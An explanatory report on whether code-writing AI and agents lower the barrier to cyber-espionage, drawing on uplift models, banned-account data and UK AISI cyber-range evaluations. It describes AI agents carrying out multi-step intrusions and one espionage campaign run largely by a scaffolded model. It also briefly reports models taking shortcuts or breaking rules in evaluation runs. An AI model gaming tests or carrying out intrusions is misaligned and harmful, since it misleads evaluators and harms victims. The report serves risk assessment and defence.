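# AI code generation and the skill needed to build cyber-espionage tools

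## Espionage tools, code-writing models and the skills involved

Cyber-espionage is the covert collection of information from other people's computers, phones and networks. Intelligence services use it to spy on one another, and governments also target companies, journalists, activists and communities in exile. Much of it relies on espionage tools, which are programs that covertly enter a device or network, stay there, and collect or send out information. For decades, people had to write these tools by hand. Language models can now write programs from requests in ordinary language, and many can also run them. The British security minister told the CYBERUK conference that "AI is lowering the barrier to entry for our adversaries" (UK government, 2026).

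Whether AI code generation lowers the barrier to cyber-espionage depends partly on which barrier is meant. Programming is only one part of the work, and in some operations it has not been the hard part.

### What an espionage operation needs

An operation starts with choosing a target, a person or organisation that holds useful information, and researching which machines and accounts matter. The operators then need a way in. Sometimes they use an exploit, a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Often they need only a convincing email that leads someone to type a password into the wrong page. Once installed, the spying software has to survive restarts and updates while it collects data, and it has to send that data to servers the operators control, which is known as command and control. Finally, someone has to read the data, possibly in a foreign language, and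 judge whether any of it is useful.

In *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities*, DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues (2021) argued against the tendency of policy debates to focus on software. They divided the field into five kinds of activity: finding flaws and writing exploits, developing malicious software, running the servers and accounts behind it, managing the operation, and training people. The last two involve very little code.

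In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) ranks people above everything else a state's cyber command needs. These include analysts who look for flaws, developers, operators, testers and system administrators. The command also needs linguists, specialists in the target's country and institutions, strategists, lawyers, and staff who register accounts and buy equipment. This list is for a military organisation that answers to a government. A small crew of spies can do without the lawyers, and probably the strategists, but would find it harder to manage without someone who reads the target's language.

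Outsiders tend to forget the expense of testing. The software has to work on machines its developers may never have seen, and the security specialist Dan Geer, whom Smeets quotes, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter there than to find an exploitable flaw. States therefore build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice and measurement, and keep databases that map the networks of possible targets. By comparison, exploits get more attention than they deserve, especially zero-days, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, said that on large networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days.

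### Who has supplied the parts

The strongest intelligence services can build all of this themselves. According to Smeets, the British agency GCHQ used its own software to break into Belgacom, a Belgian telephone and internet provider whose customers included the European Commission, and moved deeper into the company's systems in stages during 2010 and 2011. An operation like that occupies most of the specialists on Smeets's list for a long time.

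States without their own cyber-espionage service have hired contractors. The United Arab Emirates set up a surveillance agency in 2008 with the help of an American consultancy. DeSombre and colleagues recount that later contractors, most of them former US intelligence officers, found weaknesses in targets' systems, developed or acquired the software and helped the Emiratis run the operations. Such contractors provide experienced people and the training those people can pass on.

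Commercial spyware firms sell a nearly finished product that includes exploits, the espionage tool, servers and training for the client's staff. The firm does the research and engineering, while the client, usually a government, needs money, a list of targets and people to read the results. Use of these firms seems to be growing. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, attributed more of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking them. The margin was 18 to 15, out of 42 that Google could attribute, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Analysts can only count what they detect, so a difference of three does not prove much by itself, but it fits with a British intelligence assessment, which SC Media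 UK relayed from Politico in 2026, that about a hundred states have acquired commercial intrusion tools.

Criminals have their own suppliers, whose quality varies widely. Kits that exploit flaws vendors have already fixed have sold for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, often with setup guides. The open markets are full of fraudsters who prey on beginners, and DeSombre and colleagues found almost nothing there that was both new and effective. Better tools are traded in closed forums whose members vet one another.

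### Knowledge, labour and ready-made tools

A would-be spy needs knowledge, labour and access to ready-made tools to run a working operation, and may have some of these but lack others. The spy has to know how the target's systems work, where they are weak, and what to do when something unexpected happens. The labour includes preparing messages, maintaining servers and sifting through stolen mail. A person may download the tools, buy them or receive them from an employer.

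*Spying on a Budget* (2018), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes an operation that sent deceptive emails to Tibetan activists for 19 months and apparently also targeted other minorities, a media group and government agencies in Asia. The infrastructure cost a little over $1,000, and running it took only basic skills in system administration and web development. The operators relied mainly on fake login pages, so they had little need for an espionage tool in the strict sense.

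The operation took more effort than money. The operators registered 172 web addresses, apparently by hand and with typing errors in the forms, and prepared decoy documents for the emails. Citizen Lab saw little sign of automation. The operators got into at least two accounts and probably more. They were also careless, and a badly configured server let the researchers watch new addresses as they appeared. More knowledge would perhaps have helped the operators stay hidden more than it would have helped them get into accounts. By contrast, Smeets's figures show that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its campaign around the 2016 US presidential election.

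The skill an attacker needs also depends on how well the victims protect their accounts. Citizen Lab judged that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, could have weakened the whole operation. Fewer than 10% of Gmail users had turned it on at the time.

Ready-made tools were also common. In 2018, years before anyone could ask a chatbot for code, the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States examined five freely available programs that attackers had used against hospitals, banks, governments and defence organisations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools* describes their users as ranging from skilled security testers and hostile states to amateurs. One of the five, a program for controlling a victim's machine remotely, was typically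 used by criminals and low-skilled attackers. DeSombre and colleagues, also writing before chatbots could produce code, called the barrier to entry "much more of a gradual rise than a steep cliff".

A beginner without AI can therefore already use existing tools, and any estimate of uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, has to account for them. But many of the free tools work only against older systems or common mistakes, and defenders have studied them for years. The best commercial tools are expensive, and their makers sell mostly to governments. An attacker who needs more than the free tools offer and cannot buy the commercial ones has had to learn to program or find a programmer. If code-writing models change who can build espionage tools, they seem most likely to do so for these attackers.

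### From a request to a program

A code-writing model is a language model that produces programs from requests in ordinary language. Its developers train it to predict how text continues, using a very large body of text that includes a great deal of source code, along with programmers' comments and explanations. It produces a program much as it produces a paragraph, one small piece at a time, with each piece based on the request and everything written so far.

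A person who doesn't know any commands can ask a model for a script that sorts a crowded folder into subfolders by year. The model's training text contained many similar programs, so it can write a couple of dozen lines that list the files, look up each file's date, create a folder for that year if there isn't one, and move the file there.

At this point, though, the person has only text, which someone has to save and run. First attempts often fail. For example, the script might stop halfway because two files share a name, and show an error message that the folder's owner doesn't understand. With a plain chatbot, the owner copies the message back into the conversation, gets a corrected version and tries again, possibly several times.

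An agent does this part too. It is a model connected to tools that let it run programs, read the results and continue over many steps. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, provides those tools, records what the model has tried, and may divide the work among several copies of the model. Given the same request, an agent writes the script, runs it on a copy of the folder, reads the error, adds a rule for files that share a name, and runs it again until every file is in a subfolder. It then sends the owner a short message.

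The owner no longer needs to know how to interpret the error or spend an afternoon fixing the script. The first attempt also matters less, since a model that gets the script wrong can still produce a working one later. This holds only when the failure is visible. A script may run without an error message and still file holiday photographs under the year they were copied to the computer instead of the year of the holiday. The agent may well miss that mistake unless the owner has explained what a correct result looks like, so someone still has to know what to ask for and how to check it.

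The difficulty is greater for an espionage tool because it has to work on someone else's network. The folder's owner can let an agent fail ten times without consequence, but failures on a victim's network can alert its defenders. Rehearsing on a simulated copy requires knowing what the network looks like, so Geer's point about testing applies here too.

### Dual use

The file-sorting script is not suspicious, but an espionage tool also has to go through folders and pick out files. A program that copies every document on a computer to a remote server could be a backup service or a means of theft, depending on whether the owner or a stranger installed it. Security specialists call such technology dual use because both defenders and attackers can use it. One tool in the five-nation study began in 2015 as a legitimate product for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that organisations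 commission to find their own weaknesses. State groups and organised criminals later adopted it. Courses in "ethical hacking" likewise teach skills that both testers and intruders can use.

The same problem arises with code-writing models. *Hacking with AI*, a 2024 study by DFRLab, a research lab of the Atlantic Council, found that model output useful for hacking closely resembles output useful for harmless work, and predicted that this would make safeguards hard to design. A security tester and an intruder may send a model the same request, word for word, and the wording does not show whether the sender has permission to access the target system.

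### Writing a tool and running an operation

Many researchers compare cases using the shared vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes tactics, the "why" of an action, from techniques, the "how". For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic, and a particular way of extracting them from a computer is a technique. The current list has 15 tactics for organisations' networks, including gathering information, preparing resources, getting in, keeping a foothold, moving through the network, collecting data and sending it out. They have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all. Older studies count 14 because MITRE has since split the tactic of evading defences in two, as its April *Updates* (2026) record.

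In these terms, writing a tool is part of preparing resources, which attackers can do on their own computers. Most of the other tactics take place on someone else's network, where each step depends on what the attacker found in the previous one.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used the catalogue to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its model Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used the model to develop capabilities, nearly always malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a victim's network. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so the shares may not hold for attackers in general. They also do not measure how well the software worked. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten to one. The gap narrowed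 somewhat over the year. In the second half, use of the model for building capabilities fell by 12%, while use for finding accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9%.

Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so having an agent did not distinguish the dangerous ones. The dangerous accounts differed in what people had built around the agent. An espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the highest possible risk score for using 30 techniques, although dozens of accounts with medium scores used at least as many. Its operators had built scaffolding that let the model carry out long stretches of the intrusion and choose its next steps. In 2024, DFRLab had still seen no evidence that a language model could complete several phases of an attack without a human.

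Counting techniques does not measure this difference, and ATT&CK had no entries for such autonomous behaviour when Guru and colleagues did their analysis. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list new AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

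## How uplift to attackers is defined and calculated

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. After an intrusion, investigators can sometimes work out what the intruder did with a model, but they can't observe what the same person would have managed that month with a search engine and a few free tools. For example, Anthropic's risk score for the accounts it banned rates what people did with Claude, though some of them might have done most of it without Claude.

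Researchers can measure uplift with a trial in which only some participants have AI, as RAND has done with unskilled people. They can also estimate it from past attacks and expert judgement. Estimates are less direct, but they can cover attacks that nobody could stage in a trial, such as a state's best hackers breaking into a weapons manufacturer.

### Choosing the comparison

The size of the uplift depends on the starting point. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from "baseline risk", the harm that attackers would do with no AI or with AI too weak to help them, and call whatever AI adds to this "marginal risk". For biological and chemical weapons, one of OpenAI's thresholds concerns how much a model helps beginners beyond the tools available in 2021, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. In *Assessing the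 Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start from an imagined world in which AI stops improving, and ask how much worse things would get if it kept improving.

A new model could show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over last year's models, and both results would be correct because they use different baselines. A company deciding whether to release the model probably cares more about the comparison with last year's models, since attackers already have those. Anyone asking whether AI has lowered the barrier to espionage at all needs a baseline without AI, which still includes free tools and commercial spyware.

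AI can increase total harm in four ways. More people may attempt attacks, including some who previously lacked the skill. Each attacker may make more attempts because the work takes less time. A larger share of attempts may succeed, and each success may do more damage, for example if a model sifts through stolen mail that nobody would have had time to read. Murray and colleagues count attackers and attempts separately because AI can affect the incentive to attack as well as the speed of the work. The distinction also matters to defenders, because a hundred clumsy newcomers and one intelligence service working twice as fast are different problems, even if they add the same number of successful intrusions.

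### The formula

For one kind of attack over one year, Murray and colleagues multiply four numbers:

**expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success**

The probability of success is itself a product. An attack consists of several necessary steps, and failure at any of them ends it:

**P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …**

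The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance of completing step 2 once step 1 has worked. This may differ from the chance for attackers in general, because a group skilled enough to get into a network is more likely than the average group to know how to operate inside it.

Suppose 100 actors each make four attempts a year to spy on someone. In each attempt, they have to build a working espionage tool, get it onto the target's computer, and bring out useful information before anybody notices. Suppose also that, without AI, these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. An attempt then succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so 400 attempts produce 40 successes.

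If a code-writing model raises the probability of building the tools from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the overall probability of success rises to 0.18, and the same 400 attempts produce 72 successes. If the model also attracts another 100 actors, the number of successes doubles to 144.

That last figure assumes that the newcomers are as able as everyone else, which seems unlikely. Someone who needed a model to build the tool probably also knows less about getting it into a target's network and keeping it hidden. If newcomers are half as likely to succeed at each of those two steps, their 400 attempts produce 18 successes instead of 72, and the total is 90. Doubling the number of attackers then raises the number of successful operations by only a quarter, although defenders face twice as many attempts.

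Because the factors multiply, their gains do too. In the version with equally able newcomers, better tools multiply successes by 1.8 and extra actors multiply them by 2, for a total of 3.6. The ratio is undefined for complete beginners, because someone who could not have run any such operation before has a baseline of zero. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge this problem for attackers who move on to a kind of target they never attacked before. The researchers would have to estimate the new number of attacks directly, without past attacks to go on. This limitation is unfortunate because uplift is most disputed for beginners.

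*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) fills in the formula with estimates for real crimes, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. For attacks on smaller companies without AI, it estimates 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, or roughly $102 million a year. The chance of success is low because an attempt must pass every step, even though each step is fairly easy on its own. The criminals get in 60% of the time, then run their software 50% of the time, gain wider privileges 70% of the time, move through the network 65% of the time, and lock the data 80% of the time. The remaining few steps have higher success rates.

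### The bottleneck argument

One argument against worrying about code-writing models is that writing code was never the main bottleneck. Under the formula, this would be right if attackers could already build working tools reliably. If those in the invented example already did so nine times in ten, a model that never failed would raise successes only from 72 to 80, a gain of 11%. In general, perfecting a step that already works with probability *p* multiplies successes by 1/*p*, so AI can at most double the total by improving a step that works half the time.

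| 100 actors, four attempts each | Tool works | Tool gets in | Information gets out | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak toolmakers without AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Weak toolmakers, AI improves the tool | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 72 |
| Good toolmakers without AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 72 |
| Good toolmakers, AI perfects the tool | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Good toolmakers, AI helps with the other steps | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 108 |

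Some real attackers resemble the good toolmakers, if only because someone else made their tools. The group that spied on Tibetan activists relied mainly on fake login pages. In the ransomware example, the criminals rent their software from larger groups, and Murray and colleagues put the success rate for preparing tools and other resources at 100%, with or without AI.

That 100% partly reflects how the researchers record effects, so it doesn't prove that code is unimportant. They count an attacker who fails to prepare as making fewer attempts, and a better tool as a higher chance of success at a later step, such as when antivirus software inspects it. Better code can therefore raise the result without appearing under tool-building.

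The security experts SaferAI consulted about ransomware disagreed about the bottleneck. Some thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was not technical. LockBit, a well-known ransomware group, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, published code. The objection was that victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the group's name. The argument for uplift in the number of attempts was that AI could drastically cut the time needed to find flaws and write exploits, which took up most of a group's time. The counterargument was that more attacks bring more police attention.

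Spies don't need a famous name or a victim who pays, so some of these barriers matter less for espionage. The point about time probably still applies. A crew may nearly always end up with a working tool but spend half the year building it. Writing code would then hardly affect the crew's probability of success, but it would limit the number of attempts.

Code does seem to have been the obstacle in at least one kind of attack. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. They concluded that the bottleneck was developing "elite exploits", which need no action by the victim, give extensive control and work against widely used software. Their best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within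 two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks ever, so the remaining work evidently didn't take long once the exploits were public.

A worm's exploit, however, accomplishes most of what the attacker needs, since it both breaks into devices and spreads the worm, and nobody has to read what the worm finds. Spies can often use a deceptive email instead of an exploit, and they have to interpret what they collect. The evidence from worms therefore applies mostly to espionage against careful people with up-to-date devices, where the spy may have no easier way in.

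The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI no longer helps only with code. In the last row of the table, AI does not change the tool but improves the other two steps by 0.1 each. This produces 36 more successes, compared with 8 from perfecting the tool. Agents could plausibly help with steps for which a chatbot offered only advice.

Some recent assessments support this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the search for software flaws as changing from labour-intensive work into work that attackers and defenders can automate at scale. In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) write that the strongest models increase the speed, scale and complexity of attacks, and that they also strengthen defence but the costs may favour attackers. Neither publication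 measures success at particular steps. Anthropic's data on banned accounts show people using Claude far more for building tools than for moving through networks, which suggests that help with later steps was still uncommon in early 2026, at least among those who got caught.

The bottleneck argument seems fairly strong when a chatbot writes code for people who already have adequate tools. It is weaker for agents, and it does not apply to attackers who need something better than the free tools and cannot program.

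### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify uplift for nine types of attack. They sorted attackers by a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In the lowest-level scenario, an amateur with up to $1,000 sends deceptive emails to redirect a company's payments. The next seven scenarios are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against smaller and larger companies, and sabotage of smaller and larger electricity networks. The ninth is espionage by a leading state.

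To connect these scenarios to AI, the researchers used two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises solved by finding a hidden piece of text. BountyBench contains real flaws from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay people to report flaws. An expert would suppose that a particular task was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve, then estimate how likely attackers with that AI would be to complete a given step. The experts estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way.

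SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates individually, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them. For each figure, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and the process could take weeks or months. The human experts therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies.

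For all nine scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last stage was Monte Carlo sampling, which calculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range this expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. The ransomware example used 100,000 rounds. The average of the results is the expected harm, and their spread shows how unsure the experts were. Drawing all the values in a round from the same expert avoids mixing pessimists' figures with optimists'.

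The AI of 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI able to solve all the selected tasks increased it further. The amateur using deceptive emails gained the most from the AI of 2025, but otherwise Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. They also found no clear signs that AI let ransomware groups move up from smaller to larger companies. None of the four factors in the formula explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. The researchers describe the figures as illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

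#### The espionage scenario

In this scenario, a top state unit steals design files, source code and project plans from a large aerospace and weapons company. With the AI of 2025, all four factors fell slightly below the baseline, and because they are multiplied together, the expected harm fell by a large amount. Taken literally, this result means that AI made the unit less effective at espionage.

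Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time would sometimes mislead or hinder such skilled people. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when nobody expects AI to reduce anything.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 4, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives an average of 24. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a range from 8 to 12, the average drops to 10. The expected number of attackers then falls by more than half only because the expert gave a narrower range.

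The comparison with human experts is another reason to doubt the espionage result, which is best treated as a product of the method. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the resulting difference in total uplift could exceed a factor of ten. No human group estimated the uplift for espionage. A lasting negative uplift would also be strange, because a competent intelligence service that found AI unhelpful could stop using it.

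Even a sound result would have covered only the attackers who need the least help. None of the nine scenarios concerns a beginner or a small crew spying on activists or journalists. The scenarios for small criminal crews come closest, since those crews also steal passwords and data, but for money.

#### Harm in dollars

Murray and colleagues express all harm in US dollars to compare the scenarios, but acknowledge that attacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm. Dollars measure the harm from ransomware reasonably well. In their example, a victim loses an average of about $165,000 in ransom, counting both those who pay and those who refuse, and about $650,000 in recovery costs.

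Espionage rarely produces a bill like that, because when it goes well the victim never finds out and spends nothing on recovery. The harm may fall on other people, such as a journalist's source or an exile's relatives, and it depends on what the spy's employer does with the information. A calculation in dollars would put a high value on stolen missile designs but count surveillance of a persecuted minority as close to harmless, since cleaning an activist's phone costs very little. It would also miss undetected intrusions, which spies prefer. For espionage, it probably makes more sense to leave out the last factor, count the successful operations, and describe separately who suffered from them and how.

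#### Inputs from 2025

The results for "current" AI date from October 2025. On Cybench, Murray and colleagues used the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks its developer ran. They matched this to a task that had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes. On BountyBench, they had to use an older OpenAI system because nobody had added newer models to the public results. They expected this to understate the uplift.

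The researchers improvised a way to convert the scores. The OpenAI system had found five of the 47 flaws in BountyBench, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, where 1st is the easiest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest, and stopped before the total passed 113, which gave them the first 14 tasks. The simulated experts then assessed a hypothetical AI that could find the 14 easiest flaws and usually failed at anything harder, although the real system had missed many easy flaws and found some difficult ones. Neither set of tasks covers deceptive emails, which many espionage operations depend on.

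The AI of 2026 is much stronger than that of 2025. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among forecasters with strong track records. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. SaferAI's figures for an AI that solves all the selected tasks are probably a better guide to the present than its figures for the AI of 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends regularly updating models of attacks like SaferAI's, partly because the balance between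 attackers and defenders can shift.

#### Factors that affect one another

The calculation also treats the four factors as independent. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter objected that the number of attacks would rise sharply if an attack proved very profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. The commenter preferred to ask experts directly how much damage they expect. SaferAI's side agreed that the calculation's biggest drawback was probably that it is static, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single overall estimate would not show where the uplift came from.

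Profit matters less to an intelligence service than to a ransomware group, so the first half of the objection applies less to state espionage, but the second half applies fully. If many beginners use similar AI-written tools, defenders will learn to recognise them, and the chance of success may rise at first and then fall back. Murray and colleagues left out such reactions. They also left out safeguards, assuming that attackers had complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, and suggest that future versions could multiply the result by the chance of getting that access.

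### Google DeepMind's cost-based framework

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) approach uplift in terms of the resources an attacker needs. They argue that sophisticated attacks used to require so much time, expertise and equipment that most people could not attempt them, and that the main danger of AI is a sudden drop in these requirements. They therefore ask which phases of an attack require fewer resources with AI.

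The researchers selected seven typical patterns of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on other sources. They compare this selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, since it can be updated and its cost tracked over time. Cost here includes time, labour, the knowledge required, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on more targets. In each pattern they looked for bottlenecks, which are phases where attackers face serious hurdles and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. They name five bottlenecks in attacks that use malicious software: developing the software, avoiding detection, delivering it, keeping it in place and communicating with it. Only the first mainly involves writing a new program, although better code could help with all five.

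If a crew always builds a working tool eventually, AI can't raise its chance of success at that step, so SaferAI's approach would show no uplift there. But AI can still let the crew carry out more operations. Suppose each operation takes ten weeks: four to build and test the tool, one to research the target, and five to get in and go through the information. If AI reduces building and testing to one week, an operation takes seven weeks and the crew can carry out 43% more of them in a year. Even if building and testing took no time, the gain would be only 67%. If they took one week and an agent also halved the last five weeks, an operation would take four and a half weeks, and the crew could run more than twice as many as before.

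A fall in cost can thus enter SaferAI's formula as more attempts per actor, and also as more actors, when people who couldn't have spared ten weeks can spare four and a half. But an attacker who could have downloaded a suitable tool for free saves very little when a model writes one. Murray and colleagues also select a range of typical attacks, but they put more weight on the likelihood of each step and less on its cost, because they think likelihoods may work for more kinds of risk.

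Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long a phase of an attack takes with and without AI, how often it succeeds, how much skill it still requires and how easily attackers can repeat it. Their published test was narrower. It gave 50 challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, which solved 12 of them on its own. The results show which tasks the model could do, but not how many hours it would have saved a human attacker. Their map of where AI might make attacks easier therefore rests on their judgement of what the results imply. The map can help defenders decide which phases to watch, but estimating how many more operations AI would lead to still requires assumptions about who wants to spy and what has been stopping them.

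## What models can do in tests without human help

Tests in which a model works alone show how much of the work a person could hand over to it. They don't measure uplift, since nobody attempts the same attack without AI for comparison. In 2021, a person could hand over a few lines of code at a time. By December 2026, the strongest models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network that specialists had designed to be secure.

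### From fragments to whole programs

When OpenAI introduced Codex, an early code-writing model, in 2021, its researchers examined whether it could write malicious software. Codex did poorly at writing complete malicious programs but could write components for them. It easily wrote code that encrypts every file in a folder, which ransomware needs and a backup program might need too. The researchers concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to developing malicious software, and they expected more powerful models to follow.

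In 2023, Marcus Botacin, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, tested OpenAI's GPT-3. The model did poorly when he described an entire malicious program at once, but it easily wrote the parts when he described one function at a time. This helped people who already knew which functions they needed and how to fit them together, but it would have helped a beginner much less. A security company later tested models and found that the code they generated was often unreliable, TechRadar reported.

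These findings mostly concern code that a model writes before anyone has run it, and agents have since made them outdated. An agent can divide a program into functions, put them together and fix an unreliable first draft, which is the work Botacin had to do. In the most recent trials, models built and repaired their own tools during an attack. The conclusion about Codex was reasonable for that model but applies very little to the models of 2026.

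### Longer and harder exercises

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

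AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model SaferAI used to simulate experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened this to 4.7 months, which would increase it nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

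It's hard to say by how much. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The test also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. With 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rises from about two hours to 14, according to the technology news site The Decoder. AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens before any model solves them, so a low limit can make a capable model look unskilled. Some scores may instead be too high, because all five models in another AISI study took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, The Decoder reported.

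### The 32-step network

Capture-the-flag challenges usually test one skill at a time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that they were also too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built its own cyber ranges.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and a goal, which it reaches by finding and carrying out a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The designers planted the weaknesses that make this possible. AISI averages the number of steps the agent completes over several runs, so an agent that gets halfway still receives credit. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

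*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. No model completed the whole attack. The best single run reached step 22, more than two-thirds of the way through the steps. An expert would have needed only about 6 of an estimated 14 hours to get that far, so the later steps evidently take longer. These times are rough, and AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

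Larger budgets helped every time, and the gain was log-linear. This means that multiplying the number of tokens by a fixed factor adds roughly the same number of steps:

**steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)**

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model, and *b* is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. For Opus 4.6, the average rose from 9.8 steps to about 16, so *b* is about 6, and each doubling of the budget added slightly less than two steps. The curve had not flattened by 100 million tokens. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens, but nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

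An operator needs no technical skill to get better results from a longer run, only more money. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A spy who can't solve a problem might therefore pay for the model to work on it longer. But each further improvement costs more than the last, and at some point a stronger model is a better purchase.

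Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack on the company network. In AISI's April tests, it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. AISI notes that the step counts don't show why a model stalls. It may be unable to carry out the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

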